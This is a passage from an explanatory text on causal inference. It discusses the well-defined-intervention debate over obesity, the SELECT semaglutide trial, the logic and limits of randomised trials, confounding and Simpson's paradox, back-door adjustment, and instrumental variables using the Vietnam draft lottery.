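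VanderWeele also treats ambiguity as a matter of degree that depends on the outcome. A question may be too vague for us to predict someone's exact blood pressure but clear enough for us to predict whether it will be above 130. In the example of the three risks, exercise and diet both lower the man's risk, so someone who wants to know only whether a BMI of 25 would be better for him can ignore the difference between them. Smoking raises his risk, so they cannot ignore it.

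This is more reasonable than requiring complete precision, but VanderWeele gives no general rule for how much ambiguity is too much. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* suggests that no exposure studied in epidemiology may satisfy consistency in the strictest sense. Income can rise through a pay increase, a benefit or a lottery win, and there is no reason to expect these to affect health equally. The paper recommends stating clearly which variations an estimate includes, instead of just trying to remove as many as possible.

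Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce thought that what they called the restricted potential outcomes approach was making epidemiology too narrow. In their view, it treated only interventions that people could carry out as proper causes. Researchers believed that high cholesterol caused heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively, and this belief gave them a reason to look for such drugs. If they had waited for an intervention before calling cholesterol a cause, they might not have looked for one.

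Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, replied that this misrepresented the approach, which ideally called for a specific intervention but did not require a feasible one. Broadbent and his co-authors welcomed a similar clarification from VanderWeele, Hernán and others. But they noted that nearly all the textbook examples were things people could do, so students might easily conclude that interventions had to be feasible.

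Broadbent and colleagues' more difficult objection is that Hernán and Taubman applied a double standard. Hernán and Taubman treated "one hour of exercise a day" as a well-defined intervention, but an hour of running, boxing or rugby may have very different effects on health. Running could mean sprinting or jogging, and a sprint could be 100 metres or 200. If every cause needs a fully specified intervention, there is always more to specify. Broadbent and colleagues concluded that an hour of exercise is no better defined than a BMI of 25 compared with 35.

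Hernán can stop the regress where further details would not matter, although we may have to study the effects of exercise to find that point. He can also reply that an experimenter can tell people to exercise for an hour a day, observe what happens, and recommend that a health service give similar people the same instruction, while nobody can assign a BMI of 25 in this way. That difference is real. But the result for exercise may still not apply to a country where people prefer a different sport, so the difference concerns what an experimenter can repeat and does not show that exercise has only one effect.

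The critics propose "pragmatic pluralism", in which epidemiologists use whichever concept of cause suits the problem and ask "compared with what intervention?" when it helps. They also want epidemiologists to combine different kinds of evidence, because a single study rarely settles a causal question. Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith argued for a similarly broad approach in their 2016 paper "The Tale Wagged by the DAG" (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a type of causal diagram).

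Pluralism is good advice about evidence, but it does not settle what a figure for deaths due to obesity means. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, later defended calling obesity a cause more directly. They pointed out that body fat causes continuing inflammation, which can lead to diabetes, stroke and heart disease. They also said that almost all interventions on states such as obesity and high blood pressure, including surgery, diet and exercise, change people's risk by about as much as observational studies of those states predict. If that is true of obesity, the hidden versions make little difference in practice, but the trial results they described in support were about blood pressure.

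### What the semaglutide trial adds

In 2008, no drug both produced large, lasting weight loss and had been shown to prevent heart attacks in people without diabetes. Semaglutide changed this. It imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and a large randomised trial called SELECT tested whether it also protects the heart.

According to the *CVOT Summit Report 2023*, the trial enrolled 17,604 people aged 45 or over who had cardiovascular disease and a BMI of at least 27 but no diabetes. It randomly assigned 8,803 to a weekly injection of semaglutide and 8,801 to a placebo. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. Over about 40 months, semaglutide reduced the rate of these events by 20% (95% confidence interval 10% to 28%).

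The patients on semaglutide also lost much more weight. *Long-term weight loss effects of semaglutide in obesity without diabetes* reports that after four years they had lost 10.2% of their weight on average, compared with 1.5% in the placebo group. Their waists had shrunk by 7.7 centimetres, compared with 1.3.

The trial assigned people to a drug rather than to a weight, so the 20% reduction in risk is the effect of semaglutide, and not necessarily of losing a tenth of one's weight. If the drug also protects the heart in other ways, it fails condition M2 as an intervention on weight, just as smoking does because it harms the heart in other ways.

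Later evidence suggests that it does have other effects. *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control*, a review of this class of drugs, describes an analysis that attributed about 33% of the cardiovascular benefit to the reduction in waist size. Measured changes in body fat and metabolism did not explain the remaining 67%. The benefit was also similar across patients' starting weights and waist sizes. *SELECT*, a discussion of the trial, adds that the two groups' risks began to differ early, whereas patients continued to lose weight for 65 weeks. One possible explanation is that the drug reduces inflammation directly.

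A third of the benefit would be a risk reduction of roughly 7%, but this figure is much less certain than the 20%. Nobody randomly assigned patients on semaglutide to lose more or less from their waists. Those who lost more may have differed in other ways, such as taking the drug more reliably, so this part of the trial's analysis is observational. The review calls the unexplained 67% a lower bound on the contribution of other mechanisms, but this is doubtful because random errors in measuring waists would tend to make the waist's share look too small. The true share for other mechanisms could therefore be less than 67%.

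Both sides of the dispute can use these results. If most of the benefit does not depend on waist size, people who reach the same weight by another method should not expect the same protection, as Hernán and Taubman warned. But to say that a third of the benefit came through the waist, researchers have to ask what would have happened if patients had taken semaglutide and their waists had not shrunk. That question concerns the effect of the waist itself, the kind Pearl was defending. It also has the same weakness as his definition, because a waist can shrink through the loss of different kinds of fat.

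SELECT cannot answer the question in Hernán and Taubman's title either, because its patients already had cardiovascular disease and its main outcome was not death from all causes. *BMI and Mortality in UK Biobank* looked at mortality directly, using inherited gene variants that affect BMI, and concluded that a higher BMI increases the risk of death. This is evidence against the idea that weight is harmless and only the habits that go with it matter. But inheriting a tendency to be heavier is another version of the treatment. It can last a lifetime, and its effect may differ from that of losing weight at 60.

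A better test would compare several ways of losing weight. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If all the treatments improved health by a similar amount, weight loss would be the most likely explanation. If equal weight loss brought very different benefits, researchers would have to look at what else each treatment does or which kind of fat it removes. A patient deciding whether to take semaglutide can rely on the result for semaglutide, but a company developing a new weight-loss drug needs to know how much of the benefit came from losing weight.

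## What randomisation contributes

The SELECT investigators could be fairly sure that semaglutide itself prevented heart attacks and strokes because they chose at random who would get it. Random assignment supports this conclusion because it does not depend on how a patient would fare with or without the drug.

### From a coin toss to the average effect

The prima facie effect is the difference between E(Yt | S = t) and E(Yc | S = c), while the average causal effect T is the difference between E(Yt) and E(Yc). Holland explained how random assignment connects the two effects.

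1. A physical process such as a coin toss determines S, the treatment each unit gets. If the experimenters carry it out properly, S is independent of both potential outcomes.
2. Independence means that Yt has the same average among the units that got the treatment as among all units, so E(Yt | S = t) = E(Yt).
3. For the same reason, E(Yc | S = c) = E(Yc).
4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

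TPF = E(Yt | S = t) − E(Yc | S = c) = E(Yt) − E(Yc) = T

S is independent of the *potential* outcomes but not of the observed outcome. If a treatment works, the people who got it will do better, so the observed outcome will depend on S.

When the doctor treated the two healthier patients in the table of four, the groups would have differed by 4 years even if nobody had been treated. That difference is zero under independence, regardless of the confounders, including those nobody has thought of.

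### Six ways to treat two patients

The equations hold for a very large population, or on average over all the ways the coin could land, but not in every small trial. Suppose a researcher draws two of the four patients' names from a hat and treats those two. The six possible pairs are equally likely.

| Patients treated | Mean survival, treated | Mean survival, control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
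| 1 and 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The six estimates average 2, the true effect, so statisticians call the procedure unbiased. But the researcher runs only one trial, and only two of the six draws give the right answer. The first row matches the result the doctor got by favouring healthier patients, and nobody could tell from the survival figures whether favouritism or bad luck had produced it.

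Random assignment balances the groups on average over many imaginary repetitions of a trial, but not necessarily in the one trial that took place. People often overlook this and confuse an unbiased procedure with an accurate result. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright quote a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which says that a randomised estimate "constitutes the true impact of the program". They call this false because chance imbalances between the groups can make the estimate from a single trial inaccurate.

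A larger sample makes large errors less likely. With four patients, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 2.6 years. With 100 patients, 25 like each of the original four, it would be about 0.45 years, and roughly 95% of trials would give an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. With 10,000 patients, that range would be about 1.9 to 2.1.

A real researcher doesn't know both potential outcomes and has to estimate this standard deviation from the spread of outcomes within each group. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes Neyman's formula for doing this as conservative. The formula tends to overstate the uncertainty when the treatment affects people differently, because the exact figure depends on how much individual effects vary, which nobody can observe. In a tiny trial it can also understate the uncertainty. A researcher who happened to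 treat patients 1 and 2 would calculate a standard error of only 1.4 years for an estimate that is 4 years too high.

### Fisher's null hypothesis and Neyman's

Fisher used the random assignment to judge whether chance could explain a result. His null hypothesis was that the treatment makes no difference to any unit. If that is true, each unit would have had the same outcome in either group, so the researcher can fill in every missing potential outcome and work out the result under every other possible assignment.

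Suppose the researcher treated patients 1 and 2 and observed survival of 9, 7, 3 and 1 years. Under Fisher's hypothesis, those four numbers would have been the same whoever got the treatment, and the six draws would have given estimates of 6, 2, 0, 0, −2 and −6. Only one of the six draws gives an estimate as high as 6, so the probability of getting it by luck alone is about 17%. No result from this trial could have a lower probability, so four patients are too few to provide strong evidence of an effect. With eight patients, four of them treated, there are 70 possible draws, and the most extreme result could have a probability as low as 1.4%.

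For this calculation, the researcher needs to know only how the draw worked, which she does in a randomised trial. She does not need to assume anything about how survival varies in the wider population.

Neyman's null hypothesis was that the average effect is zero. For a drug that helps half its patients and harms the rest equally, Neyman's hypothesis is true and Fisher's is false. Rejecting Fisher's hypothesis shows that the treatment affects someone, but not that it does more good than harm. A government deciding whether to pay for a programme usually needs to know the average effect, which Fisher's calculation cannot test.

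Tests of whether a treatment's average effect is zero must rely on approximations that can fail. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of a treatment that has no effect on average but helps a few people enormously, as a small loan might help a few gifted entrepreneurs. A standard test that should wrongly detect an average effect 5% of the time did so in 14% of trials with 50 people and 6% of trials with 1,000.

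The economist Alwyn Young reanalysed 53 papers on randomised trials in leading economics journals. For 30 to 40% of the individual effects reported as significant, he could not reject Fisher's hypothesis that the treatment had affected nobody. Many of these researchers had randomised properly but overstated what their results showed.

### What can go wrong after the draw

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not stay that way. Suppose the researcher assigns patients 1 and 4 to treatment. This should give the correct estimate of 2 years if both take it, but patient 4 refuses and lives for 1 year. Comparing patient 1, who took the treatment, with the three who did not gives an effect of 6 years. Comparing the groups as assigned gives 1 year. The second comparison keeps the benefit of randomisation, but it estimates the effect of *offering* the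 treatment, which is smaller than the effect of the treatment itself when some people refuse.

Incomplete follow-up causes a similar problem. If patient 4 takes the treatment but moves away and loses touch with the researcher, only patient 1 remains in the treatment group, and the estimate rises from 2 years to 5.

Patients and doctors may also behave differently if they know who is getting the treatment. Investigators try to prevent this by blinding, which means concealing the assignment, often with a placebo. Blinding can fail even when the randomisation was perfect. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, blinding failed because of side effects for nearly half of the women on hormones but only a small percentage of those on the placebo.

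Even a trial without these problems estimates only an average effect. Holland suggested estimating the effect separately in different groups of patients. If the estimates differ, the treatment cannot affect everyone equally. If they agree, a constant effect becomes more plausible, but people within each group may still respond differently.

Medians are particularly easy to misread. Suppose three patients would live 1, 5 and 9 years without a drug and 6, 4 and 8 years with it. The drug takes a year each from two patients and gives five years to the other, but median survival rises from 5 years to 6, which can look like an extra year for the typical patient. The derivation of T relies on the difference between two means being equal to the mean of the individual differences, which is not generally true of medians.

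*On randomized experimentation in education* (Raudenbush, 2018) describes a trial in 79 Tennessee schools that randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to large or small classes. Some earlier studies had suggested that pupils learned more in large classes, almost certainly because good teachers attract more pupils. The trial found that smaller classes could significantly improve reading and mathematics, though this result may not apply elsewhere.

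California then spent about a billion dollars reducing class sizes, and observers came to regard the effort as a failure. Schools had to find many more teachers, some apparently unskilled, and richer districts seem to have hired good teachers away from poorer ones. The Tennessee trial had given small and large classes equally skilled teachers on average. Its result was sound but did not include the effect of a whole state hiring at once.

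Programmes that pay parents to send their children to school have been easier to transfer, though the size of their effect varies widely. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates from several countries, ranging from a fall in attendance of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, with all but four in the expected direction. They think these programmes often work because many countries have what the programmes need, including schools close enough to attend and parents who want the money. This knowledge, which doesn't come from the randomisation, helps a government judge whether the programme would work in a new place.

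### When a coin toss is unnecessary

An experimenter can test a light switch without randomisation by leaving it off, looking, turning it on and looking again. Holland's scientific solution to the Fundamental Problem explains why this is reasonable under two assumptions. Temporal stability means that a unit's response to a condition does not depend on when the condition occurs. Causal transience means that having been in the control condition does not change how the unit later responds to the treatment. If both assumptions hold, the two observations give Yc and Yt for the same room.

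The fourth grader who tries two arithmetic programmes does not meet the second condition. After a year on the standard programme she knows more arithmetic, so her score after a further year on the new one would not show how she would have done if she had started with the new one.

The physicist with two matching samples relies instead on what Holland called unit homogeneity, the assumption that both units have the same potential outcomes. This requires more than an equal effect on both units. All four patients gain 2 years from treatment, but comparing patient 1 with treatment to patient 4 without it gives an estimated effect of 8 years, because these two patients would have lived for different lengths of time without treatment.

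Randomisation is unnecessary where investigators understand and control the other causes of the outcome well enough. It is most useful for studying patients, pupils and fields of crops, which differ in many ways that investigators cannot see.

William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", thought that a knowledgeable experimenter could do better than random assignment, even with crops. Deaton and Cartwright believe he was right about precision. Someone who knew the order of the four patients' health could treat patients 1 and 4 and get exactly the right answer. But she could not use Fisher's calculation, since no other draw was possible. Even if she had tossed a coin to decide whether to treat patients 1 and 4 or patients 2 and 3, there would be only two possible draws, and the lowest probability she could report would be 50%.

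Fisher compromised by randomising within blocks of similar units. If the researcher pairs patient 1 with 2 and patient 3 with 4, then tosses a coin within each pair, the possible estimates are 4, 2, 2 and 0. The mean is still 2, and the two worst results can no longer happen. Pairing also requires some knowledge of the patients' health, but a mistaken pairing would only make the estimate less precise, whereas a mistake in a deliberate assignment could bias it.

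### Rubin's argument to Bayesians

Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data come in, and some have seen no reason to allocate treatments at random. The statistician L. J. Savage thought a Bayesian should choose the experimental layout "that promised to tell him the most". Once the results are in, it may also seem irrelevant whether patients got the treatment by coin toss or by a doctor's choice.

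Rubin disagreed. Some writers trace the motto to his 1975 paper, which *Causes*, a set of online notes, lists as "Bayesian Inference for Causality: The Importance of Randomization". The phrase may therefore have first appeared in a defence of randomisation. *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (Rubin, 1978) treats causal inference as predicting unobserved potential outcomes.

Suppose a doctor treats the patients who look strongest to her and does not record her impressions. Her decision not to treat a patient is then evidence that he looked weak, so a Bayesian who wants to predict how he would have done with treatment has to model her judgement. The prediction may depend heavily on what the Bayesian assumes about her. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes the need to model her judgement.

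Rubin's argument also lets a Bayesian leave the assignment process out of the analysis when treatment is assigned not by coin toss but in a known way from recorded facts, such as age. But if a hospital treats everyone over 60 and nobody younger, there are no untreated patients over 60 to compare with the treated ones, even though the rule is fully known. The estimate then depends on an assumption about how survival changes with age. Rubin recommended randomised designs because they make a Bayesian's conclusions less sensitive to assumptions of this kind.

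### Critics of randomised trials

Fisher wrote that randomisation "relieves the experimenter from the anxiety of considering innumerable causes". The philosopher Peter Urbach argued in 1985 that randomisation does not deserve this confidence, and that experimenters should control the factors they have reason to think relevant. John Worrall, also a philosopher, added that there are so many possible confounders that some will probably be unbalanced in any given trial. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* (Saint-Mont, 2015) supported this with simple mathematical models, in which random assignment typically produced considerable imbalance in small and medium samples.

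Fisher warned in 1926 that, under random assignment, most experimenters would be "shocked to find how far from equally the plots distribute themselves". Senn (2011), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, argues that a valid inference does not require balance, because the standard error already allows for the combined effect of all the imbalances on the outcome. He also calls it a myth that large trials are more balanced than small ones. The average difference between the groups does shrink as a trial grows, but the standard error shrinks along with it, so the remaining imbalance is just as large relative to the uncertainty the researcher reports.

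Senn argues that researchers should still take account of an imbalance they have noticed, and uses a game of dice to explain how it differs from one they cannot see. Before anyone rolls two dice, the chance of a total of ten is 1 in 12. If one die has landed on six and we can see it, the chance is 1 in 6. If it has landed but is still hidden, the right answer is still 1 in 12. An unmeasured confounder is like the hidden die. But if the records show that the treated patients were much older, age is like the visible die, and we should adjust for it.

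Worrall accepts that randomisation has the one real advantage of stopping doctors from choosing who gets the treatment. Austin Bradford Hill introduced it for this reason in a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin. As Deaton and Cartwright point out, other fixed schemes can do this too, as long as nobody's hidden knowledge affects the assignment. Treating every second patient might not be enough, because a doctor who knows what the next patient will get can delay admitting a sick one.

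Worrall's most troubling example is extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. In early use, the death rate fell from 80% to 20%. The developers still felt they had to run a randomised trial, designed so that each success made the next baby more likely to get the same treatment. The one baby given conventional care died, and all eleven given ECMO lived. Other doctors wanted a more standard trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies given conventional care died, and none of the nine given ECMO did.

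If ECMO had made no difference to any baby in the second trial, all four deaths would have occurred in the conventional group about 5% of the time, ignoring the rule that investigators used to stop the trial. This is not overwhelming evidence by itself. Worrall can reasonably say that the earlier results, together with a good understanding of the disease, were already enough to justify using ECMO. But 40% of the babies on conventional care died, compared with 80% of past patients, so the comparison with past patients may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial gave a fairer idea of the benefit's size, though it is hard to argue that this justified withholding ECMO from ten more babies.

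Deaton and Cartwright conclude more generally that randomised trials deserve no special status. They think ignoring what scientists already know is wasteful, and that the best method depends on the question. They accept that randomisation is useful for convincing people who do not share the investigator's beliefs, but regard convincing such people as a poor model for science as a whole.

In *Comments On*, a response to their paper, Imbens is more optimistic than they are about how social scientists use experiments. Raudenbush agrees with much of the paper's advice, especially about applying results elsewhere, but defends random assignment for programmes that researchers introduce in order to study them. People who choose to join a new school programme usually differ from those who don't, and without randomisation researchers have to assume that the recorded characteristics account for all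 the relevant differences. Raudenbush also says that policy changes sometimes create comparable groups without a lottery.

Raudenbush's position is the most convincing of these. Urbach, Worrall, and Deaton and Cartwright are right that an unbiased estimate can be badly wrong and that prior knowledge can improve a design. But researchers who rely on prior knowledge instead of randomisation may be mistaken about which causes matter, and without a known distribution of errors they cannot calculate how far off they might be.

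### Defining an effect and estimating it

Drawing names from a hat to decide which of the four patients get the treatment affects which outcomes we see, but the treatment would still add two years to each patient's life. A treatment can therefore satisfy the motto even if nobody assigns it at random.

Randomisation does not guarantee that the effect a researcher wants to know is well defined either. Researchers can manipulate anything they can assign at random, so a trial satisfies the motto for the treatment it assigns, but they may be interested in the effect of something else. Employers' responses to randomly assigned names do not settle what "the effect of race" means, and assigning semaglutide in SELECT did not define the effect of weight. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments*, sets out what a trial needs to deserve the label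 "gold standard". His first assumption, which randomising cannot establish, is that the question is about the effects of a manipulable cause.

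## Estimating effects without an experiment

In ordinary practice, doctors usually have reasons for choosing which patients get a treatment. A researcher who has only the hospital's records can still estimate the treatment's average causal effect, but she has to rely on assumptions about those reasons instead of the random assignment used in a trial.

### Ignorability and positivity

Let L stand for the covariates that the hospital recorded before treatment, such as how ill each patient was. Ignorability is the assumption that, among patients with the same value of L, the treatment S is independent of the potential outcomes Yt and Yc. Doctors may strongly favour the sickest patients, but their choice between two equally sick patients must not be related to anything else that affects recovery. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that epidemiologists usually call this assumption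 unconfoundedness, and social scientists call it selection on observables.

The researcher also needs positivity, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment:

0 < P(S = t | L = l) < 1 for every value l that occurs in the population

Positivity fails if doctors treat every severe case, because the records then contain no untreated severe cases for comparison. Researchers can check positivity roughly by counting the treated and untreated patients of each kind. Recording more covariates often makes ignorability more plausible, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy. Twenty yes-or-no covariates distinguish over a million kinds of patient, and most of those groups will be empty. Researchers then rely on a statistical model to estimate the missing outcomes.

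With both assumptions, the researcher can work out what would happen on average if everyone got the treatment.

1. The mean of Yt over the whole population is a weighted average of its means at each value of L, so E(Yt) = Σ E(Yt | L = l) P(L = l), where Σ means adding up over all the values l.
2. By ignorability, the treated patients at each value of L represent everyone at that value, so E(Yt | L = l) = E(Yt | S = t, L = l). Positivity guarantees that such patients exist.
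3. By consistency, Yt for a treated patient is simply the observed outcome Y.

The same steps give E(Yc), and subtracting one from the other gives the standardisation formula:

T = Σ {E(Y | S = t, L = l) − E(Y | S = c, L = l)} P(L = l)

The researcher can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the records.

### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. The doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

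| Severity | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) | +10 points |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | +10 points |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) | −14 points |

The crude comparison in the last row makes the treatment look harmful, even though treated patients did better among both mild and severe cases. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

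To standardise, the researcher weights each recovery rate by the share of all patients who have that form of the disease, which is one half. If everyone got the treatment, 70% would recover (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%). If nobody did, 60% would recover (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%). The estimated effect is therefore +10 percentage points.

The crude comparison uses the same four recovery rates but weights them differently. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group, so the crude figure mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of severe illness.

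### A confounder that nobody recorded

The answer of +10 is correct only if the doctors' choices among equally ill patients were unrelated to the patients' chances of recovery. Suppose instead that the treatment has no effect, but the doctors preferred to treat patients who looked fit and did not record this.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered | Recovery rate in both groups |
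|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, fit | 80 | 80 | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| Mild, frail | 20 | 10 | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Severe, fit | 320 | 192 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Severe, frail | 80 | 8 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Combining the fit and frail patients gives exactly the numbers in the first table. The researcher, who cannot see fitness in the records, would again report an effect of +10 points, although the treatment is useless in this case. Standardising on fitness as well as severity would give the correct answer of zero, but she could not learn from the records that she needed to do so. Having a million patients instead of a thousand would only make her more confident in the wrong figure.

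She can look for warning signs outside the table. If the treated patients had also spent fewer days in hospital than equally ill untreated patients in the year before their treatment, the treatment cannot be the reason, and she should suspect a hidden difference between the groups. Finding no such sign would not establish ignorability, because a hidden difference might not affect earlier hospital stays. She can also ask the doctors how they choose whom to treat, and calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain her result, as Jerome Cornfield did for smoking and lung cancer.

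### The same correlations from different causes

The two explanations of the hospital's figures are an example of a general limit on what anyone can learn from observation alone. Structural equations make this easy to see. In the first of the following systems, X affects Y:

X = U

Y = ½X + V

In the second, X has no effect on Y, but an unmeasured variable H affects both:

X = H + U

Y = H + V

Let H, U and V be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. In the first system, U has variance 2 and V has variance 1.5. In the second, H, U and V each have variance 1. In both systems, X and Y then each have variance 2, and their correlation is 0.5. For normal variables with mean zero, the variances and correlation determine the entire joint distribution, so no sample of X and Y, however large, could be evidence for one system over the other.

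The two systems still respond differently to interventions. Under do(X = 2), the mean of Y is 1 in the first system and 0 in the second, where setting X does not affect Y, just as fixing a barometer's needle does not affect the weather.

An experiment on X or a measurement of H would settle the matter. Researchers have developed "causal discovery" methods that can sometimes distinguish between such systems without an experiment, for example when the variables are not normally distributed. But these methods need their own assumptions, often including that there is no hidden cause like H.

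### Choosing covariates from a graph

Researchers can use what they know about the causes at work to decide what to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for doing this. The researcher first draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, including causes she could not measure. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from the treatment to the outcome begins with an arrow *into* the treatment. In the hospital example, treatment ← severity → recovery is a back-door path.

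A set of covariates L meets the criterion if it contains no effect of the treatment and blocks every back-door path. Whether L blocks a path depends on the variables along it:

- If a variable on the path is a common cause of its two neighbours, or a link in a chain from one to the other, adjusting for it blocks the path.
- If a variable on the path is a common effect of its two neighbours, it blocks the path as long as nobody adjusts for it. Adjusting for it, or for one of its own effects, removes the block.

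The rule about common effects means that adjusting for more covariates can make an estimate worse. Suppose that wealthier patients are more likely to get a treatment and more likely to have seen a specialist beforehand. Patients with a family history of the disease are also more likely to have seen a specialist, and they are less likely to recover. If there are no other connections, the only back-door path is

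treatment ← wealth → specialist visit ← family history → recovery

with both arrows in the middle pointing at the visit. The crude comparison is correct here. But among patients who saw a specialist, those who are not wealthy are more likely to have a family history, since something must have brought them there. Comparing treated and untreated patients within this group would therefore make the treatment look better than it is. A researcher who adjusted for everything in the records from before the treatment could fall into this trap.

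When L meets the criterion and positivity holds, the standardisation formula gives the result of an intervention. In the barometer example, we weight the storm rates at low and high pressure by how common each pressure is, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 whatever the barometer reads. This is the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle by hand, and we can calculate it from days on which nobody touched the barometer.

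All of this relies on the graph. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens describes Pearl's approach as offering answers "if you tell me how the world works". He complains that Pearl leaves the choice of graph to experts in each subject and illustrates the method mainly with toy models. His criticism of the examples is fair, but it is not a reason to prefer ignorability, which is also an assumption about how the world works. With a graph, a critic can at least see which missing arrow to dispute. Imbens accepts that graphs can make assumptions clearer and simplify problems with many variables.

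### Natural experiments

A researcher can avoid having to measure every confounder by finding a change in the treatment that had little to do with them. Economists call this a natural experiment. *Labour by Design* describes how David Card and Alan Krueger studied New Jersey's decision to raise its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992. They surveyed fast-food restaurants before and after the increase, in New Jersey and across the border in Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change. Employment in New Jersey rose slightly compared with Pennsylvania. The two states did not need to be alike, but Card and Krueger had to assume that employment would have changed by the same amount in both without the increase.

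A natural experiment can help even where positivity fails. Israel limits classes to 40 pupils, so a school with 40 pupils in a year can teach them in one class, but a school with 41 has to split them into two classes averaging 20.5. If every school followed the rule, no school with 41 pupils would have a single large class. But schools with 40 and 41 pupils are probably very similar in other ways, so a researcher can compare schools just below the limit with schools just above it. The result applies to schools near the limit and may not hold for much larger or smaller ones.

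### The Vietnam draft lottery

Men with poor prospects in civilian work may be more likely to enlist, while the armed forces turn away men who fail health and aptitude tests. A plain comparison of veterans with other men could therefore make military service look better or worse for earnings than it is. During the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery to decide whom to call up first. The economist Joshua Angrist used this lottery to estimate the effect of service on earnings in his 1990 paper *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*.

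A televised drawing gave each date of birth a number from 1 to 365. The authorities called men in order of number, up to a ceiling of 195 for those born in 1950. The lottery did not fully determine who served, because some men with high numbers volunteered and many with low numbers failed the tests. Among white men born in 1950, about 35% of those eligible for the draft served, compared with 19% of the rest, a difference of 15.9 percentage points.

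In 1981, the draft-eligible men earned $488 less on average than the others. Angrist divided this by the difference in service:

−$488 / 0.159 ≈ −$3,070

Out of 100 eligible men, about 35 served, compared with about 19 out of 100 ineligible men. If the lottery number made no difference to the earnings of men who would have served, or stayed out, whatever their number, then the eligible group's whole shortfall of 100 × $488 comes from the 16 or so men who served because of their number. That is roughly $3,000 for each of them.

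The estimated loss is about $2,200 at 1978 prices, with a 95% confidence interval from about $100 to $4,300. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the service rates, which came from a survey of a few hundred men. Angrist got a more precise result by combining several birth years, and concluded that white veterans were earning about 15% less in the early 1980s than they would have without serving. He found no clear effect for nonwhite men, but the lottery changed their rate of service much less, so those estimates were very imprecise.

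He suggested that the veterans had lost about two years of civilian work experience, and his model implied that the gap would close around age 50. The gap seems to have faded by 1999, when these men were in their late forties.

Statisticians call the lottery number an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. *Labour by Design* sets out the four assumptions that Angrist and Imbens later identified behind the division:

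- Random assignment: the instrument is independent of the potential outcomes and of how each person would respond to the instrument.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Monotonicity: the instrument does not push anyone in the opposite direction. Nobody would serve if ineligible but refuse if eligible.
- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment for at least some people.

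The lottery gives good reason to believe that draft eligibility was unrelated to other causes of earnings, and Angrist found no difference in earnings between eligible and ineligible men before the draft. Relevance is also easy to check, since eligibility clearly raised military service among white men.

Exclusion is much like Woodward's condition M2, and a lottery cannot guarantee it. Some men stayed in college to avoid the draft. If a low number led men to get more education, and this raised their earnings, the lottery affected earnings by a route other than service. Angrist pointed out that the estimate would then understate the loss from serving. Service also entitled veterans to financial help with their studies, but that help did not violate exclusion, because it was an effect of serving.

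Monotonicity seems likely here, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose 20% of men serve only if eligible and lose $1,000 by serving, while 10% serve only if ineligible and lose $3,000. Eligible men would then earn $100 more on average than ineligible men, and their rate of service would be 10 percentage points higher. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in service rates gives an estimated gain of $1,000 from service, even though both groups lose money by serving.

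If all four assumptions hold, the division gives the average effect on "compliers", the men who served because of their lottery number. It does not give the effect on men who would have volunteered anyway, who made up most of those who served. A government that wants to know how much conscription harms the men it drafts may need this figure, but it would be a mistake to use it to advise volunteers.

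Few instruments are as good as a lottery. Angrist and Krueger used season of birth as an instrument for education, because US school rules allowed pupils born early in the year to leave after slightly less schooling. Men born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less education and earned about 1% less, which implies that a year of schooling raises earnings by roughly 10%. But birthdays aren't random, and later researchers found that mothers' characteristics vary with the season in which they give birth. If family background explained even a small part of the 1% difference, dividing by a tenth would make that error ten times larger in the estimated effect of a year of schooling.

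### Writing down the trial

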